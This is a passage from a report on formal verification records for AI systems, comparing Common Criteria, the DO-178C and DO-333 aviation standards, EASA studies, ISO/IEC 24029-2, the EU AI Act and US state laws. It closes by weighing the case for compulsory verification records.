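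This was one project, run by the author, Tan, who doesn't claim that the wing is safe. But deciding in advance what counts as a pass is worth copying in a verification record, because it would stop a developer from quietly treating a timeout as a pass.

### Common Criteria at its highest levels

Common Criteria (2022) is the security standard that ANSSI's Coq rules support. It has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. From EAL6 upwards, developers must supply a formal model of selected security policies, such as who may read which data. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal description of its high-level design. It also requires independent evaluators to confirm all of the developer's test results, whereas at EAL6 they confirm a selection.

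In EAL7's official name, "formally verified design and tested", the words "formally verified" describe only the design. EAL7 requires a complete mapping from the source code to the design, but its list of requirements doesn't include a proof that the code is correct. A product can therefore reach EAL7 without the kind of proof seL4 has.

Developers list their assumptions and the threats they considered in a document called the security target. They also have to keep their development tools under version control. The definitions of the levels don't cover how to judge whether a proof tool is sound, so detailed guidance such as ANSSI's is useful.

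Companies use the upper levels. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) describes the firm's work building formal models for chip makers whose products go through EAL6 evaluations, for which ANSSI issues the certificates. EAL7 is practical only for products with a few tightly focused security functions. A small program that approves or rejects an AI system's actions might qualify, but a language model wouldn't.

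### What aviation requires of a formal method

Software on civil aircraft usually has to meet the standard DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, which came out in 2011, explains how developers can use formal methods to meet some of the objectives. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, summarise the 2010 draft, which their group helped to write. The draft's requirements can be compared with the toy network's record:

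| Requirement in the draft | The toy network's record |
|---|---|
| Every notation has exact, mathematically defined syntax and meaning | VNN-LIB 2.0 does, but ONNX doesn't |
| The developer justifies that the method is sound | A certificate and an exact checker |
| The developer describes and justifies every assumption | The assumption register |
| A review or analysis shows that the formal statement captures the requirement | The review of the query |
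| Properties proved for the source code also hold for the compiled program | The limit on rounding errors covers only part of this |
| The set of requirements is complete, if proofs replace some of the tests | Missing |

The first row shows that the lack of a formal meaning for ONNX is a practical obstacle to certification. The last row is even harder to satisfy. Complete requirements state the right output for every input, but the toy network's claim states only that the output is above -2. Developers often train a network because they can't write down the right answer for every case. If they can't show that the requirements are complete, the draft requires them to measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. This measurement reveals little about a neural network, because a single test can run nearly all the code.

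The 2010 draft also keeps testing as the main way to verify the compiled program. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides, repeats that some testing is always necessary.

AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that DO-330, a companion document covering tools, has five qualification levels. The lowest is for tools that can miss an error but can't introduce one, which is true of most verifiers because they don't change the network. The highest is for tools that can introduce errors into the most critical software. A tool's qualification applies only to one project, so a record that mentions a "qualified verifier" should name the project and the task.

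Qualifying a large verifier takes a lot of work. In a 2017 study for NASA, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated an alternative in which the verifier writes a certificate and the developer qualifies only the program that checks it. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that this is feasible for the model checker Kind 2. They also prepared the documents for qualifying Kind 2 itself. Qualifying only the checker should also suit neural-network verifiers that write certificates.

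In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller show what the evidence can look like in practice by applying theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight guidance system. Developers who are new to DO-333 would probably learn more from these examples than from the standard.

### Standards for neural networks

DO-178C and DO-333 are about software that people design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied what formal methods could contribute when the software is a neural network. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their 2023 report, in which they concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. These properties are among the objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning.

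The report's example is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake is less urgent than it would be in flight. The report recommends no particular tools and warns that existing ones need to handle larger networks. It is a feasibility study, so developers can't cite it as a standard that their product meets.

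The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unfinished. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, gave a target date of June 2026. At the time of the presentation, members were still working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Further guidance on how to apply it should follow in 2027.

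The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's safety levels, A and B, which would leave the networks that most need proofs to a later edition. Collision avoidance would probably fall under one of those levels, so the first edition may exclude the use represented by ACAS Xu, the field's best-known benchmark.

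Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is working towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran until 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Outside aviation, the closest standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. A developer could follow it carefully and still find that half the properties are false, or that the verifier times out. Auditors therefore need to see the results as well as a statement that the developer "applied ISO/IEC 24029-2".

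### What AI laws ask developers to write down

Laws on AI apply to many more companies than these standards do, but they ask for much less detail about proofs.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, to prepare technical documentation before they sell the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what it has to contain. The list doesn't mention formal proof, but parts of a verification record would fit under several of its headings:

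| Item in Annex IV | What a verification record could supply |
|---|---|
| Key design choices and the assumptions behind them | The assumption register |
| Tools from other companies and how the provider used them | The verifier, its libraries and their versions |
| Measures of accuracy and robustness | The number of properties proved, refuted and unsettled |
| Test logs, and test reports with dates and signatures | Logs of each run, and results from the certificate checker |
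| Changes to the system over its lifetime | Which proofs lapsed and which the developer repeated |

Providers have to show this documentation to the authorities, but they don't have to publish it. That makes it easier to include certificates that reveal a network's weights, though the public can't check those certificates.

The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in products that already had their own safety rules from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Developers should check the current text of the Act and note in the record which version they followed.

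Three US states regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

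SB 53 doesn't mention formal proof, and a developer can publish a framework, report incidents and undergo an audit without proving anything. Proofs about a whole frontier model aren't currently feasible. But SB 53 requires frameworks to cover how developers protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and the software that protects them may be small enough to verify. A developer who relied on such a proof could summarise it in the framework and give an auditor the full record.

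The Illinois audits could make the most difference, because an auditor with a certificate or an exported Lean proof can rerun the check without relying on the developer's account of it. In New York, a coverage map could help a developer work out within the 72 hours whether a failure came from a part of the system the proof covers.

### Whether to make verification records compulsory

The main argument for compulsory records is that developers currently decide for themselves what "formally verified" means. In the libcrux case, outsiders had to search the source code to find which modules had proofs. A required coverage map would have given customers that information at the start, and a regulator could have checked the map against the build.

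Records are also taking less work to produce. Scott and colleagues completed CopilotVerifier in just under a year by building on existing tools, whereas projects to verify an entire compiler have usually taken several people several years.

Even so, cost is a serious objection. Common Criteria describes EAL4, which requires no formal models, as the highest level likely to be economically feasible when upgrading an existing product line. A rule that demanded more might lead small companies to give up on proofs or leave the market to large competitors.

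Aviation's experience also shows that a published standard may go unused. Moy (2017) reported in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that five years after DO-333 was adopted, no one had acknowledged using it in a certification project. Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, so he had a commercial reason to want more interest in it. He blamed the lack of agreement about how to apply the standard, since suitable tools already existed. A new rule for AI would face the same problem unless regulators published worked examples with it.

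Few people can review these records, either. According to the description of a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, most practising engineers didn't understand soundness well. AI tools can now explain a proof to a beginner, but an auditor who relies on such an explanation can't easily tell when it is wrong. Tan cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

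This makes false confidence the most worrying objection. A reviewer with little time may approve a product because its form is complete. Developers would also have a reason to choose properties that are easy to prove, such as robustness to a change in a single pixel. Requiring every company to submit proofs would probably make both problems worse.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Regulators could leave formal verification optional but require a record from any company that tells customers or officials its AI system is formally verified. The public part of the record could be short, listing the exact property, the hash of the model, the assumptions, the coverage map and the outcome of every query. Companies with a real proof should already have most of this information. Companies without one could still sell their products but would have to stop calling them verified.
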